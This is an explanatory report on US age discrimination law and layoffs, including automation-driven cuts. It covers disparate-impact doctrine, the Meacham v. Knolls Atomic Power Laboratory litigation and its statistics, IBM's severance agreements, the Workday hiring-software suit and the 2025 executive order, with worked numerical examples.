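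An employer's reason for a layoff can be closely tied to age without being age itself. In *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993), a company had dismissed a 62-year-old man shortly before he completed the ten years' service that would have secured his pension. The Supreme Court held that this was not age discrimination, because the company had acted on his length of service, which can differ from age; a 38-year-old might have ten years with an employer and a 60-year-old only two. The company could still be liable under federal pension law, and an employer that uses pension status as a stand-in for age can still be liable under the ADEA. Lower courts have applied similar reasoning to pay. If the invented insurance firm dismissed its best-paid claims processors purely to save money, the processors would probably lose a disparate-treatment claim, even though 45 of the 50 were 40 or over.

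A worker must also prove that the employer would not have made the same decision but for her age, though age need not be the only cause. The Supreme Court set this standard by five votes to four in *Gross v. FBL Financial Services* (2009). Jack Gross, a 54-year-old insurance manager, had lost many of his duties to a younger woman he once supervised. A jury found for him after the judge told it that age need only have been a motivating factor, and the Supreme Court rejected that instruction.

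Suppose a manager scores four employees on a 40-point scale and dismisses the one with the lowest score. A 57-year-old woman gets 20 points, and the next lowest gets 25. The manager took three points off her score because he assumed that people her age can't learn new software. Without the bias she would have scored 23 and still lost her job, so under *Gross* she loses her case. If he had taken off six points, she would have scored 26 without the bias and kept her job, so she would win. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race and sex, an employer is liable if the worker proves that bias was one motivating factor, even if she would have lost the job anyway. In that case, though, the employer can avoid paying damages.

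### Claims that don't depend on intent

For more than two decades, federal appeals courts agreed that the ADEA allowed disparate-impact claims, but after *Hazen Paper* some ruled that it did not. The U.S. Supreme Court settled the question in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), a case about police pay in Mississippi. The city had given proportionately larger raises to officers with less than five years' service, to bring starting salaries up to the regional average. About 66% of officers under 40 received raises of more than 10%, compared with 45% of those over 40.

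Five of the eight justices who took part held that workers can bring disparate-impact claims under the ADEA, though all eight agreed that these officers should lose. Four of the five relied mainly on the Act's wording. The ADEA forbids employers to classify staff in ways that "adversely affect" someone's status because of age, and Title VII has the same clause for race and sex. The Court had already read the Title VII clause to cover neutral rules with unequal effects. The ADEA also excuses actions based on "reasonable factors other than age". The four justices reasoned that this exception matters mainly in disparate-impact cases, because an employer that acted on something other than age has not intentionally discriminated. Justice O'Connor and two colleagues disagreed, arguing from the Act's text, history and purposes that Congress meant to forbid only intentional bias.

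Justice Scalia supplied the fifth vote because he thought the Court should defer to the enforcement agency, the EEOC, which had long accepted such claims. The Supreme Court abandoned that kind of deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), but it said that earlier rulings based on such deference remained binding, so workers can still bring these claims.

To win, workers must identify the specific practice that harmed them and show that it produced a substantial disparity. A worse overall result for older people isn't enough. The Jackson officers failed to identify a practice within the pay plan. They would have lost anyway, because the Court found it reasonable for the city to base raises on seniority and rank to match salaries elsewhere.

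Race and sex claims are easier to win because employers have to meet a stricter standard of justification, known as business necessity.

| | Age (ADEA) | Race or sex (Title VII) |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional bias | Age must have made the difference | Bias need only have been one motivating factor |
| Employer's defence to a disparate-impact claim | It relied on a reasonable factor other than age | The practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity |
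| If a less harmful method would have worked as well | The employer can still win | The employer loses if it refused to adopt that method |

The last row matters most in layoffs, because a worker can nearly always think of a fairer way to make the cuts. The justices treated age differently because it sometimes affects a person's capacity to do a job, and because intentional age bias has been less common than bias against the groups that Title VII protects.

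The claim may not help people looking for work. The clause behind it covers how an employer treats "his employees", and federal appeals courts in Atlanta (2016) and Chicago (2019) have held that job applicants can't bring the claim. In those regions, a 58-year-old who lost her job to software and was then rejected under another firm's neutral hiring rule would have to prove that the firm intended to discriminate by age.

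### A scoring sheet at a nuclear laboratory

The longest-running test of these rules came from a layoff at the Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory in New York, where the contractor KAPL designs nuclear propulsion systems for the US Navy. The layoff had nothing to do with automation, but KAPL chose whom to dismiss using the kind of scoring that a firm might use after automating. *Meacham v. Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory* (2004), a ruling by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, describes the process in detail.

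For 1996, the government cut KAPL's staffing by 108 jobs and gave it new work that KAPL said required 35 new hires, so it had to eliminate 143 existing jobs. It first offered $20,000 to employees with at least 20 years' service if they left voluntarily, and 107 accepted. Managers in sections still over budget then listed staff whose skills they considered surplus and scored each person on a sheet.

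| Criterion | Points | How managers set the score |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 0 to 10 | Average of the last two appraisals |
| Flexibility | 0 to 10 | Could the person's documented skills be useful in other assignments, and was the person retrainable? |
| Critical skills | 0 to 10 | Were the skills essential to the laboratory's work, and were they hard to find inside it or outside? |
| Service | Up to 10 | 2 points for 2 to 5 years, rising in steps to 10 for more than 20 years |

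The people with the lowest totals lost their jobs. The service score should have helped older staff, but managers' judgments could easily outweigh it. Suppose a 57-year-old engineer with 25 years' service and a 34-year-old engineer with four years' service both get 7 points for performance. The older engineer gets eight more points for service. If a manager gives her 3 for flexibility and 3 for critical skills, and gives her colleague 8 for each, she ends up with 23 points to his 25.

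KAPL laid off 31 people, 30 of whom were over 40. Twenty-eight of those laid off sued. Janice Madden, the workers' statistical expert, found that service scores had no effect on who lost a job and performance scores had very little. The scores for flexibility and critical skills mattered most, and they also depended most on managers' opinions.

KAPL had told its managers to check for unequal effects, but the check it carried out could hardly have found any. A human resources employee compared the average age of the whole workforce before and after the layoff. KAPL had more than 2,000 salaried staff, so laying off 31 people who were on average 15 years older than the rest would have lowered that average by less than three months.

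The written guidelines contained a better check. They defined a "serious discrepancy" as a selection rate for one group more than 120% of the rate for everyone. Managers had put 245 people on the sheets, 179 of them over 40. They laid off 16.8% of the older people and 12.7% of the whole list, a ratio of 132%. But the result depends on which rate is used, and the layoffs would have passed a check based on who kept their jobs. Regulators often test hiring by whether one group's success rate is at least four fifths of another's. Here 83% of the older people and 98% of the younger ones kept their jobs, and 83 is about 85% of 98.

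### How likely was 30 out of 31?

Statisticians approach such a result by supposing that age played no part and working out how often chance would produce one at least as lopsided. About 60% of KAPL's 2,063 salaried staff were over 40. If each of the 31 picks had a 60% chance of landing on someone over 40, the probability of 30 or more such picks is

31 × 0.6³⁰ × 0.4 + 0.6³¹ ≈ 0.0000029.

The first part covers the 31 positions in which the one younger person could appear, and the second covers a layoff with no younger person. The result is about one in 348,000, the figure Madden gave the jury.

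Her other calculations compared the 31 people with smaller groups.

| Comparison pool | Share over 40 | Expected number over 40 among 31 | Madden's odds of 30 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| All salaried staff | About 60% | About 19 | 1 in 348,000 |
| Staff compared section by section | Varies | Not given | 1 in 6,639 |
| The 245 people on the sheets | 73% | About 23 | 1 in 1,260 |
| People on each sheet separately | Varies | Not given | 1 in 73 |

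An exact calculation for the 245 people, which accounts for the pool shrinking with each pick, gives longer odds of about 1 in 2,500. The formula above treats the picks as independent and gives about 1 in 1,350, so Madden may have used a similar method. Either way, the odds were far longer than the usual threshold of 1 in 20.

The odds shorten because managers had put a larger share of older staff than of younger staff on the sheets before anyone compared scores, and the sheets with the most older people also had the most layoffs. If everyone on a sheet is over 40, an age-blind manager can only choose someone over 40. Comparing people within each sheet therefore leaves out any bias in how managers drew up the lists. Comparing them with the whole workforce includes that bias, along with innocent reasons for the difference, such as budget cuts in sections that happened to have older staff.

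For the invented insurance firm, the outcome could depend on which pool of workers the court examines. The firm dismissed older and younger claims processors at the same rate, so there was no disparity within that unit. But 45% of its 200 staff were 40 or over, and chance alone would put 30 or more of them among the 50 dismissed only about once in 90 tries. A court that used the firm-wide pool would therefore find a significant disparity caused by the choice of what to automate. The older processors would then have to challenge that choice as the specific practice, and the firm could answer that the software was better at processing claims than at selling. In its 2004 ruling, the Second Circuit accepted that employers are free to decide that layoffs are necessary. It declined to count a hiring freeze or a wider buyout as an alternative because these would have replaced the layoff rather than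 corrected the scoring. Under that approach, workers have a better chance of challenging how an employer selected people than its decision to cut jobs.

The size of a layoff also matters, because a small one can be biased without producing a statistically significant result. If 60% of an employer's workers are over 40 and it dismisses five people at random, the chance that all five are over 40 is about 1 in 13, which isn't low enough to be statistically significant.

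A tiny probability also does not rule out other explanations. KAPL objected that Madden had not excluded causes such as real differences in skill. The court replied that in a disparate-impact case, a large disparity is enough to raise an inference of causation, and it is then up to the employer to justify the practice.

### From the verdict to the order for a second trial

In July 2000, after a five-week trial on liability, the jury rejected every claim of intentional bias but found for 26 of the 28 workers on disparate impact. It also found that KAPL had acted wilfully, which entitled them to double back pay. These findings are compatible because an employer can be reckless about breaking the law without wanting to harm older people. The jury awarded nearly $5.1 million, which the trial judge cut to about $4.2 million. By then some of the workers had returned to the laboratory in lower jobs,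 including a materials-testing specialist who came back as a janitor.

The Second Circuit upheld the verdict in 2004. It agreed that KAPL had a legitimate reason to cut staff while keeping critical skills, but held that the workers could win by showing that another method would have worked equally well. KAPL could have written tests for flexibility and critical skills that left less room for managers' bias. But after *City of Jackson*, showing this was no longer enough, and the Supreme Court sent the case back.

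In 2006, the Second Circuit reversed the earlier result in *Meacham v. Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory* (KAPL), with one judge dissenting. The majority thought that the workers had failed to prove the scoring unreasonable. By KAPL's own account in its *Conditional Cross-Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2010), the company trained managers to use the criteria and had senior managers review the rankings, and an industrial psychologist testified that every personnel system he had seen in decades included those four criteria. The workers accepted at trial that the criteria could be reasonable, but argued that unconscious age bias had influenced the scores.

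In June 2008, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled seven to one in *Meacham v. Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory* that the employer must prove that the factor it relied on was reasonable. The exemption excuses conduct that the Act would otherwise prohibit, and whoever relies on an exemption normally has to prove that it applies. The employer therefore has to convince the jury, and loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. Justice Souter, who wrote the opinion, expected this to matter mainly where the reasonableness of a factor was "obscure for some reason", according to Occupational Health & Safety's *High Court Clarifies Employers' Burden in Age Discrimination Claims* (2008). A rule such as length of service is usually easy to defend, but a score for flexibility or fluency with AI tools may take more explaining.

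The ruling left open whether KAPL had met that burden, and the parties then argued over whether it had properly raised the defence at all. Homer (2009), the magistrate judge who had run the trial, held in *Meacham v. Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory* that KAPL had not properly raised it, and reinstated the verdict. KAPL had listed the defence in its first response to the lawsuit but did not mention it by name again for eight years. This may have been a sensible strategy, because under the rules at the time of the trial KAPL needed only to state a business justification, and the burden of proof stayed with the workers.

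Seven months later the Second Circuit's *Meacham v. Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory* (2009) set it aside again. The judges reasoned that the Supreme Court had implicitly rejected the argument that KAPL gave up the defence, and that the law had changed so often that neither side deserved to win without another trial. They ordered a new trial on liability only. The workers asked the Supreme Court to review that ruling, but it declined in October 2010 (SCOTUSblog, *Meacham v. Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory*, 2010), so the order for a second trial stood more than 14 years after the layoff. The appeal rulings don't show whether that trial took place or the parties settled.

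The EEOC rewrote its rules in response to *City of Jackson* and *Meacham*. Its 2012 regulation lists considerations for deciding whether a factor is reasonable, including whether the employer trained its managers, limited their discretion to judge people subjectively and checked the effect on older workers. A 2010 draft also listed whether other options were available. KAPL objected that this brought back the search for alternatives that the Supreme Court had ruled out, and the EEOC dropped that consideration from the final list.

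### Can workers over 50 sue on their own?

At KAPL, the disparity was plain across the whole over-40 group. But employers can treat people in their forties very differently from people in their fifties. Suppose a firm has 300 staff, 100 in each of three age groups, and lays off 30.

| Age | Staff | Laid off | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 40 to 49 | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| 50 and over | 100 | 18 | 18% |

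The firm laid off 20 of its 200 workers aged 40 or over. That is 10%, the same rate as for younger staff, so a test that compares those two groups shows no disparity. But workers aged 50 and over lost their jobs at three times the rate of everyone else, and age-blind selection would lay off 18 or more of them only about once in 680 tries.

In 2009, Pittsburgh Glass Works, which made glass for cars, cut about 100 salaried jobs and let individual managers choose whom to lay off with little guidance. The workers' expert found a significant disparity for those aged 50 and over, but not for everyone aged 40 and over. In *Karlo v. Pittsburgh Glass Works* (2017), the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, held that workers can sue over a disparity like this.

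The judges reasoned that the ADEA forbids discrimination because of age, not because of membership in the over-40 group. The Supreme Court had applied the same reasoning to intentional bias in 1996, when it allowed a 56-year-old to sue after his employer replaced him with a 40-year-old man. In a 1982 race case, it had also held that a good overall result doesn't excuse a practice that shuts out particular people. If only the total for everyone over 40 counted, a firm could offset heavy job cuts among its oldest staff by sparing people in their forties.

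Appeals courts elsewhere had reached the opposite conclusion. The Second Circuit cited its own 1997 rule that a policy must affect the entire protected class. In 1999 the Eighth Circuit, which covers several Midwestern states, worried that an employer planning a layoff would have to balance its cuts across an almost endless number of age groups. The employer might then choose people by age to keep the numbers even, which the Act is meant to prevent. Workers could also look at the results first and choose the age cutoff that made the figures look worst.

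Choosing the age cut-off after a layoff lets an expert test several, which raises the chance of finding a disparity where none exists. At the usual threshold, that chance is 5% for each test. An expert who ran four independent tests, each with a different cut-off, would find at least one false disparity about 18.5% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴). Age groups such as 45 and over and 50 and over share many of the same people, so the true figure would be lower but still above 5%. The Third Circuit thought that judges could deal with this problem by excluding unsound statistics, and that employers would still have the defence of a reasonable factor other than age.

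A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so that with four cut-offs each result must have less than a 1.25% probability of arising by chance. The trial judge in *Karlo* excluded the expert's analysis partly because it lacked this correction, and the Third Circuit told the court to reconsider. The invented firm's result would still be statistically significant after the correction, since odds of 1 in 680 are a probability of about 0.15%. In New York its workers over 50 would still have no disparate-impact claim under the whole-class rule, while in Pennsylvania the firm would have to justify how it chose whom to lay off.

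## How have age claims over layoffs fared?

Workers rarely win disparate-impact claims in court, and there is no good count of those about age and layoffs. *Was the Disparate Impact Theory a Mistake?* (Selmi, 2006) comes closest, covering disparate-impact employment rulings in a legal database for selected years between 1983 and 2002. Workers succeeded in 25 of the 130 federal appeals court cases (19.2%), but in 15 of those 25 the court only sent the case back to a lower court.

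The table shows what happened in the trial courts.

| Year | Cases | Workers won | Workers defeated an attempt to end the case early | Employer won before trial | Employer won at trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 25 | 11 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| 1987 | 31 | 7 | 2 | 13 | 9 |
| 1991 | 35 | 4 | 6 | 20 | 5 |
| 1996 | 26 | 1 | 2 | 21 | 2 |
| 1999 | 24 | 1 | 4 | 18 | 1 |
| 2002 | 30 | 2 | 2 | 26 | 0 |
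| All | 171 | 26 | 17 | 101 | 27 |

Leaving out the 17 unfinished cases, workers won 16.9%. They won outright almost as often as employers won at trial, so the employers' advantage came from cases that judges ended before trial. For comparison, Selmi cites studies that put workers' success rate in federal job discrimination cases generally at about 35%. In half of the 43 trial-court successes, workers also won a claim of intentional discrimination, so the disparate impact claim may have added little in those cases.

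No age claim in Selmi's sample succeeded on its merits. Xerox, Aetna, Scott Paper, Entergy and Unisys all defeated disparate-impact claims over layoffs between 1995 and 1999. But judges dismissed many age claims in those years because their appeals courts didn't allow disparate-impact claims under the ADEA, a rule that *City of Jackson* later ended. Selmi therefore gives no total for age claims. Nobody appears to have published a comparable count of age claims since, or any count limited to layoffs.

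Published rulings also leave out settlements. Selmi cites a 1995 study by George Rutherglen in which employers won 26% of age cases once settlements were counted, compared with 47% of other job discrimination cases. Sprint paid $57 million in 2007 to about 1,700 former employees who alleged age bias in its layoffs, and Hewlett-Packard's two successor companies agreed in 2023 to pay $18 million to 357 former employees. The averages are about $34,000 and $50,000 a person before legal fees.

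Workers have sometimes won layoff cases by showing how managers chose whom to lay off. In 1980 the federal appeals court in Denver upheld a finding that Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory, had discriminated against staff aged 52 to 64 in a 1973 layoff, partly because of age bias in its performance ratings. The KAPL workers won their first trial in a similar way, but appeal judges later set the verdict aside.

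### Why most claims fail

A claim can fail at the start if the worker can't name the practice that caused the harm. KAPL's staff could point to a scoring sheet. Workers whose managers chose by private judgement have a harder time identifying a practice, and Selmi argues that they usually do better by alleging intentional bias, because the evidence concerns how a particular manager made the choice.

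Statistics from small layoffs are rarely convincing. In a 1999 race discrimination case, a federal judge in Minnesota held that figures for ten people could not prove a disparity.

Larger numbers don't help if the employer can justify its choice, and Selmi thinks supporters of disparate-impact claims have underestimated this step. Courts have readily accepted skill as a reason. In *Pippin v. Burlington Resources* (2006), the appeals court in Denver treated performance and the skills a company needed after a restructuring as reasonable grounds for choosing whom to keep. An employer that selected people for their fluency with AI tools would probably rely on rulings like this one. But the Supreme Court has since required employers to prove that their reasons were reasonable, so the same defence might now need more evidence.

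Courts have disagreed about whether saving money justifies layoffs that fall more heavily on older workers. In 1983 the Eighth Circuit ruled for a professor whose college had cut tenured posts to save money, holding that the savings did not justify the effect on older staff. By 1994 the Sixth Circuit was requiring workers to show that their employer targeted them "because they were old, not because they were expensive". Selmi still called the question unresolved in 2006. *City of Jackson* didn't settle it, because the city was matching salaries elsewhere, not trying to shed expensive staff.

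Many other claims never reach a judge because the worker signed a release in return for severance pay or agreed to take disputes to a private arbitrator.

### What employers must disclose to buy a release

A release is a promise not to pursue legal claims against the employer. Courts usually enforce a valid release, whatever the claim. *TCS worker signed the severance deal, sued anyway* (Santiago, 2026) reports a ruling that blocked a class action by a worker who had signed within a week and initialled every page.

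Congress made releases of age claims harder to obtain in 1990, when it passed the Older Workers Benefit Protection Act (OWBPA). It was particularly concerned about large layoffs, in which a single worker can't easily see whether age played a part. Under the Act, a release of age claims is valid only if the worker's consent is "knowing and voluntary", and the employer must meet a list of conditions:

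- The release must be clear enough for the average participant to understand, must mention the ADEA, and can't cover claims that arise after the worker signs.
- The employer must offer something the worker wasn't already owed, and must advise her in writing to consult a lawyer.
- A worker who leaves alone must have 21 days to decide, rather than the 45 in a group layoff. Either can withdraw within seven days of signing.
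- In a group layoff, the employer must also supply the list of job titles and ages for the decisional unit.

The last condition gives workers evidence just as the employer is asking them to give up their claims. Suppose the invented insurance firm offers a 58-year-old claims processor $20,000 for a release. She could instead sue for $120,000 in lost pay, of which she would keep $80,000 after her lawyer took a third. If she has a one in ten chance of winning, suing is worth $8,000 to her on average, so she would do better to sign. If the list shows that nearly everyone selected was over 55, and her lawyer now puts her chance at four in ten, suing is worth $32,000. Most people with a mortgage would still find the certain $20,000 attractive. But an employer whose list skews toward older workers may have to pay more for releases or risk a lawsuit.

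A mistake in a release can leave the employer open to an age claim. In *Oubre v. Entergy Operations* (1998), the Supreme Court allowed a worker to sue even though she had signed a release and kept the severance money, because the release didn't meet the conditions of the Older Workers Benefit Protection Act. Even a valid release can't stop a worker from filing a charge with the EEOC, though it can prevent her from collecting money as a result.

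### IBM's severance agreements

IBM has spent two decades in court over agreements its departing employees signed. In the early 2000s, its standard agreement had workers give up age claims, but it also included a promise not to sue that exempted those claims. In *Thomforde v. IBM* (2005), the Eighth Circuit held the release invalid because workers couldn't be expected to understand the combination. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned employers that the ruling might require them to explain a release's terms to workers.

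IBM later used a different agreement that released nearly every claim except those under the ADEA. Workers kept their age claims but had to arbitrate them individually rather than in a collective action. Public Justice, which represents one of these workers, contends in *Rumsey v. IBM* that IBM left age claims out of the release to avoid disclosing the ages of the people it was laying off.

That worker, Michael Rumsey, lost his job in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in March 2016, when he was 52. Kelley (2025), the federal judge in *Rumsey v. IBM*, describes what happened next, taking most of the facts from Rumsey's complaint. IBM offered him a month's salary and three months of health and life insurance, and he signed within the 30 days allowed. In July he filed a charge with the EEOC, which investigated it along with charges from 61 other former employees.

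After a four-year investigation, the EEOC told the workers at the end of August 2020 that it had found reasonable cause to believe that IBM had discriminated by age in layoffs between 2013 and 2018. It cited witness testimony and messages from management, and calculated that older workers made up 85.85% of the people IBM had considered for layoff. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing the share of older workers in the affected units, since it would be remarkable if they were 50% of the staff but unsurprising if they were 80%. The messages are probably stronger evidence. According to Public Justice, the EEOC found that IBM's top managers had pressed for an aggressive reduction in the number of older workers to make room for younger ones.

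IBM denies this. Its chief human resources officer, Nickle LaMoreaux, told staff that "there was—and is—no systemic age discrimination at our company", according to SHRM, an association of human resources managers. A finding of reasonable cause normally leads to talks between the agency and the employer, and is not a court judgment. When the talks failed, the EEOC told Rumsey in August 2021 that he could sue.

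He filed for arbitration 89 days later, within the 90 days the ADEA allows for a lawsuit. IBM argued that he was almost five years late because the agreement required him to start arbitration within 300 days of losing his job, the same period he had for filing an EEOC charge. That deadline would have fallen in December 2016, long before the EEOC had finished gathering evidence.

Courts have split over how far employers can limit age claims by agreement. The Second Circuit's *Estle v. International Business Machines Corp* (2022) held that the OWBPA's disclosure rules apply when workers give up the right to be free from age discrimination, but not when they give up a procedure for enforcing it, such as a collective action. In August 2023 the same court upheld a 300-day deadline for arbitration claims (Barry, Chan and Bonfanti, *Limited Time Period in Which to Assert Arbitration Claims Upheld*).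 In October 2025 Judge Kelley ruled the deadline invalid because First Circuit precedent made the ADEA's time limit part of the right itself, which an employer can't ask a worker to sign away.

Kelley acknowledged that more rulings favored IBM, although none bound a Massachusetts court. Many of those cases also involved people who had not filed their own EEOC charges and wanted to rely on a colleague's, whereas Rumsey had filed one. A worker with his history may therefore have a claim in Boston but not in New York.

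None of these rulings decides whether IBM's layoffs were discriminatory. That question has largely moved to arbitration, which produces few public results. More than 100 former employees were pursuing individual age claims there in 2020, according to Generations, a journal of the American Society on Aging. Public Justice's *Hiding from Justice* says IBM laid off more than 20,000 Americans over 40 between 2013 and 2018, so these claimants were a small fraction. Each had to prove a company-wide pattern alone, using a statistical expert who might cost more than the claim was worth.

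New allegations against IBM were still appearing in September 2026, when *Stray Slack message allegedly exposed IBM's plan to replace older workers* (Romero, 2026) described claims that internal documents had called veteran staff "dinobabies" and "old heads".

### Can workers challenge the decision to automate?

All of these disputes are about how an employer chose people to lay off or what it asked them to sign. The hypothetical insurance firm caused much of the harm to its older workers earlier, when it chose to automate claims processing but not sales.

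If the firm automated claims processing to get rid of older staff, the processors could sue for disparate treatment under the ADEA, which makes no exception for technology. They would need evidence of that motive, and a business case for the software would usually give the firm a good defense.

Without such a motive, their prospects look poor. In 1994 the Sixth Circuit appeals court wrote that the ADEA does not shield older workers from "the often harsh economic realities of common business decisions", which it said included downsizing, plant closings and relocations. In 1992 Judge Richard Posner of the Seventh Circuit wrote that a company cutting wages or benefits for legitimate reasons need not study the effect on each age group, or prove that it couldn't have saved the money another way. The Second Circuit took a similar view of the decision to hold a layoff at KAPL.

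None of these rulings concerned software that replaced people, and the first two came before the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the ADEA. Workers could now argue that an employer's choice of which department to automate disproportionately harmed older employees. The employer could often answer that it automated the work the software could do. That answer would be weaker if the software worked equally well in a department with younger staff and the employer could not explain why it had started with the one with older staff.

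Decisions an employer makes after adopting the software are easier to challenge. The employer has to decide whom to train, whom to move into the new jobs, and how to score people for the jobs that remain. These decisions leave records and usually involve several candidates, so a worker can compare herself with the people who did better.

### Workers the Act leaves out

The ADEA covers only workers aged 40 and over, and *Cline* lets employers favour older workers over younger ones within that group. In that case, General Dynamics and a union had agreed in 1997 to end health insurance for future retirees, except for workers who were then at least 50. Workers in their forties sued and lost by six votes to three.

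The young people who have lost openings in the occupations most exposed to AI have no federal age claim, even if an employer openly prefers experienced staff. But some states, including Minnesota and New York, protect adults of any age from age discrimination at work.

People over 40 who are looking for work have less protection than those who already have a job. Two appeals courts have held that applicants can't bring disparate-impact claims. In 2016 the court in Atlanta ruled against Richard Villarreal, who had applied at 49 to be a salesman for the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds. The company had told recruiters to look for people two to three years out of college. In 2019 the court in Chicago ruled against Dale Kleber, a 58-year-old lawyer who had applied for a job limited to people with no more than seven years' experience. The employer hired a 29-year-old.

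### Mobley v. Workday

A California court could decide whether older applicants can challenge hiring software. Derek Mobley says he was turned down for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruitment tools to sort applications. In 2023 he sued Workday itself, alleging bias by race, age and disability.

In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed the age claim against Workday to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which let other applicants aged 40 and over join. According to Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, she reasoned that they all shared one question, whether the software disadvantaged people over 40, even if employers might weigh its recommendations differently.

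Workday then argued that applicants can't bring disparate-impact claims under the ADEA, citing the Atlanta and Chicago rulings. Lin disagreed on 6 March 2026. According to HR Dive (2026), she was persuaded by the EEOC's long-standing view that the Act covers applicants, though she did not have to follow it. Her decision doesn't bind other courts. She also dismissed some of the state-law claims but let the plaintiffs rewrite them, and in June she refused to dismiss discrimination claims against the company (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*).

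More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for wider classes covering race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the people who joined, and that recruiters at each employer made the decisions. Workday also says that applicants reported the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

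These are one side's arguments, and applicants' reports of rejection are a crude way to compare employers. Workday also says the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages, which may be a more serious problem for them. To show disparate impact, they need the success rates of both older and younger applicants, but everyone who joined the age claim is 40 or over. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

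### The 2025 order against disparate impact

Workers with disparate-impact claims have had less help from the federal government since April 2025, when President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14281. The order made it federal policy "to eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability in all contexts" as far as possible, as quoted in *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), a yearly review by the law firm Seyfarth Shaw.

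The EEOC then took down its 2023 guidance encouraging employers to check AI tools for unequal effects, and eliminated the jobs of many of its statisticians and labour economists. In a memo on 15 September 2025, it told staff to close every charge based only on disparate impact by the end of the month. Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers' Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025) reported that the workers were to receive letters by 31 October, after which they had 90 days to sue. Workers who didn't yet have a lawyer could therefore lose their claims by the end of January.

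A former Amazon delivery driver sued the EEOC in October 2025 for closing her charge under the memo. She had alleged that delivery quotas denied drivers bathroom breaks and harmed women more than men. She argues that Title VII and the ADEA require the agency to investigate such charges. Seyfarth Shaw doubts that one person's case will change the policy.

Private claims continue because the order binds federal agencies, not courts. The law firm Venable's *Another Blow to Disparate Impact* (2025) notes that the order leaves existing case law in place. The ADEA also lets workers sue without the EEOC's permission 60 days after filing a charge. The EEOC can still investigate intentional bias, and it kept open charges that combined disparate impact with another claim.

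Workers lose the help of an agency that can get an employer's records and pay for the analysis. Rumsey's lawyers say the EEOC's inquiry into IBM uncovered evidence he didn't have. Seyfarth Shaw sees an opening for private lawyers to challenge hiring software, but notes that they have avoided large hiring cases because of the cost and the difficulty of identifying who was harmed.

### State claims and the Unisys layoff

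Workers can also bring claims under state laws, and the order doesn't apply to state agencies or courts. In September 2026 a former Unisys engineer sued the technology company under Minnesota's human rights law over a layoff that ended his job in March, when he was 73 and had worked there for more than 46 years. *46-year employee says Unisys layoff targeted only older workers* (Romero, 2026) describes the complaint.

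The complaint, which draws on the list of ages that Unisys had to disclose, says the company considered 176 people, from their twenties to their seventies, and selected 13 for layoff, all of them 59 or older. A preliminary analysis for the engineer found that staff aged 60 and over were about 19 times as likely as others to lose their jobs. The report of the complaint doesn't give how many of the 176 were 59 or older. Even if half were, a random selection of 13 people would all come from that half only about once in 13,000 tries.

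Somebody chose the cutoff of 59 after seeing the results, but that makes little difference when the result is this lopsided. Another possible explanation, besides chance and age bias, is that Unisys cut work on older products that its longest-serving engineers maintained. The engineer was one of three people responsible for a decades-old operating system, though he says the company was still selling it and had him working on a project for the US tax authority when it let him go.

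He also alleges that Unisys gave his work to younger employees and, on his last day, announced new training and bonuses for remaining staff. He says it later turned him down for another job in favour of a younger applicant, partly because he had complained of age discrimination. He claims both intentional bias and disparate impact, and wants his job back, lost pay and damages. Romero reported the suit the day after it was filed, before any court had ruled on it. The outcome may depend on how Unisys chose the 13, which he says it never explained.

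## What protects workers with caring responsibilities when jobs are cut?

US federal law does not protect caregivers as a group, so a worker who loses her job while looking after a child or a sick parent has no equivalent of the list of ages and the federal law for people over 40 that the Unisys engineer could use. Nixon Peabody's *EEOC signals interest in combating caregiver discrimination* (2022) explains that treating a caregiver badly may still be unlawful if the reason is a characteristic the law does protect, such as sex. So caregivers have to bring their claims under laws on sex, pregnancy, disability and family leave, each of which leaves some of them out.

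Suppose the invented insurance firm dismisses Processor C because of a low rating that followed several weeks at home with a sick child.

### Mothers, fathers and pregnancy

In 1966 Ida Phillips applied for a job as an assembly trainee at Martin Marietta, an aerospace manufacturer. The company turned her away because it did not accept applications from women with children below school age, though it employed men who had them. Most of the people it hired for the job were women, and the lower courts found no sex discrimination. The Supreme Court disagreed in *Phillips v. Martin Marietta* (1971), holding that Title VII does not allow an employer to have one hiring policy for mothers of young children and another for fathers. The Court left open whether the company could justify the policy by proving that family duties interfered more with women's job performance than with men's.

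If C is a mother, and the firm kept a father with the same rating and absences, *Phillips* gives her a good claim. A manager's remarks can also be evidence. In 2009 the federal appeals court in Boston let a mother of triplets take her case against the insurer WellPoint to a jury. A manager had said she lost a promotion partly because of her children and how much she had to do. But an employer that treats mothers and fathers equally harshly does not discriminate by sex in this sense.

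Pregnant workers have specific legal protections. Since 1978 the law has required employers to treat them as they treat others who are similarly able to work, but it doesn't stop employers from including a pregnant woman in a layoff. The Pregnant Workers Fairness Act, in force since June 2023, also requires reasonable adjustments for pregnancy, childbirth and related medical conditions. The EEOC planned to propose a new interpretation of that phrase in November 2026, according to J. J. Keller's *The EEOC's 2026 regulatory agenda includes changes to the PWFA* (2026). Neither law covers the later years of childcare.

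### Neutral rules that fall on women

A rating formula that marks everyone down for absence may still harm women more than men, because women take more leave to have and look after children. Workers can bring disparate-impact claims over such a formula under Title VII, and the employer must meet the stricter test of business necessity. The 2025 executive order doesn't stop workers from suing.

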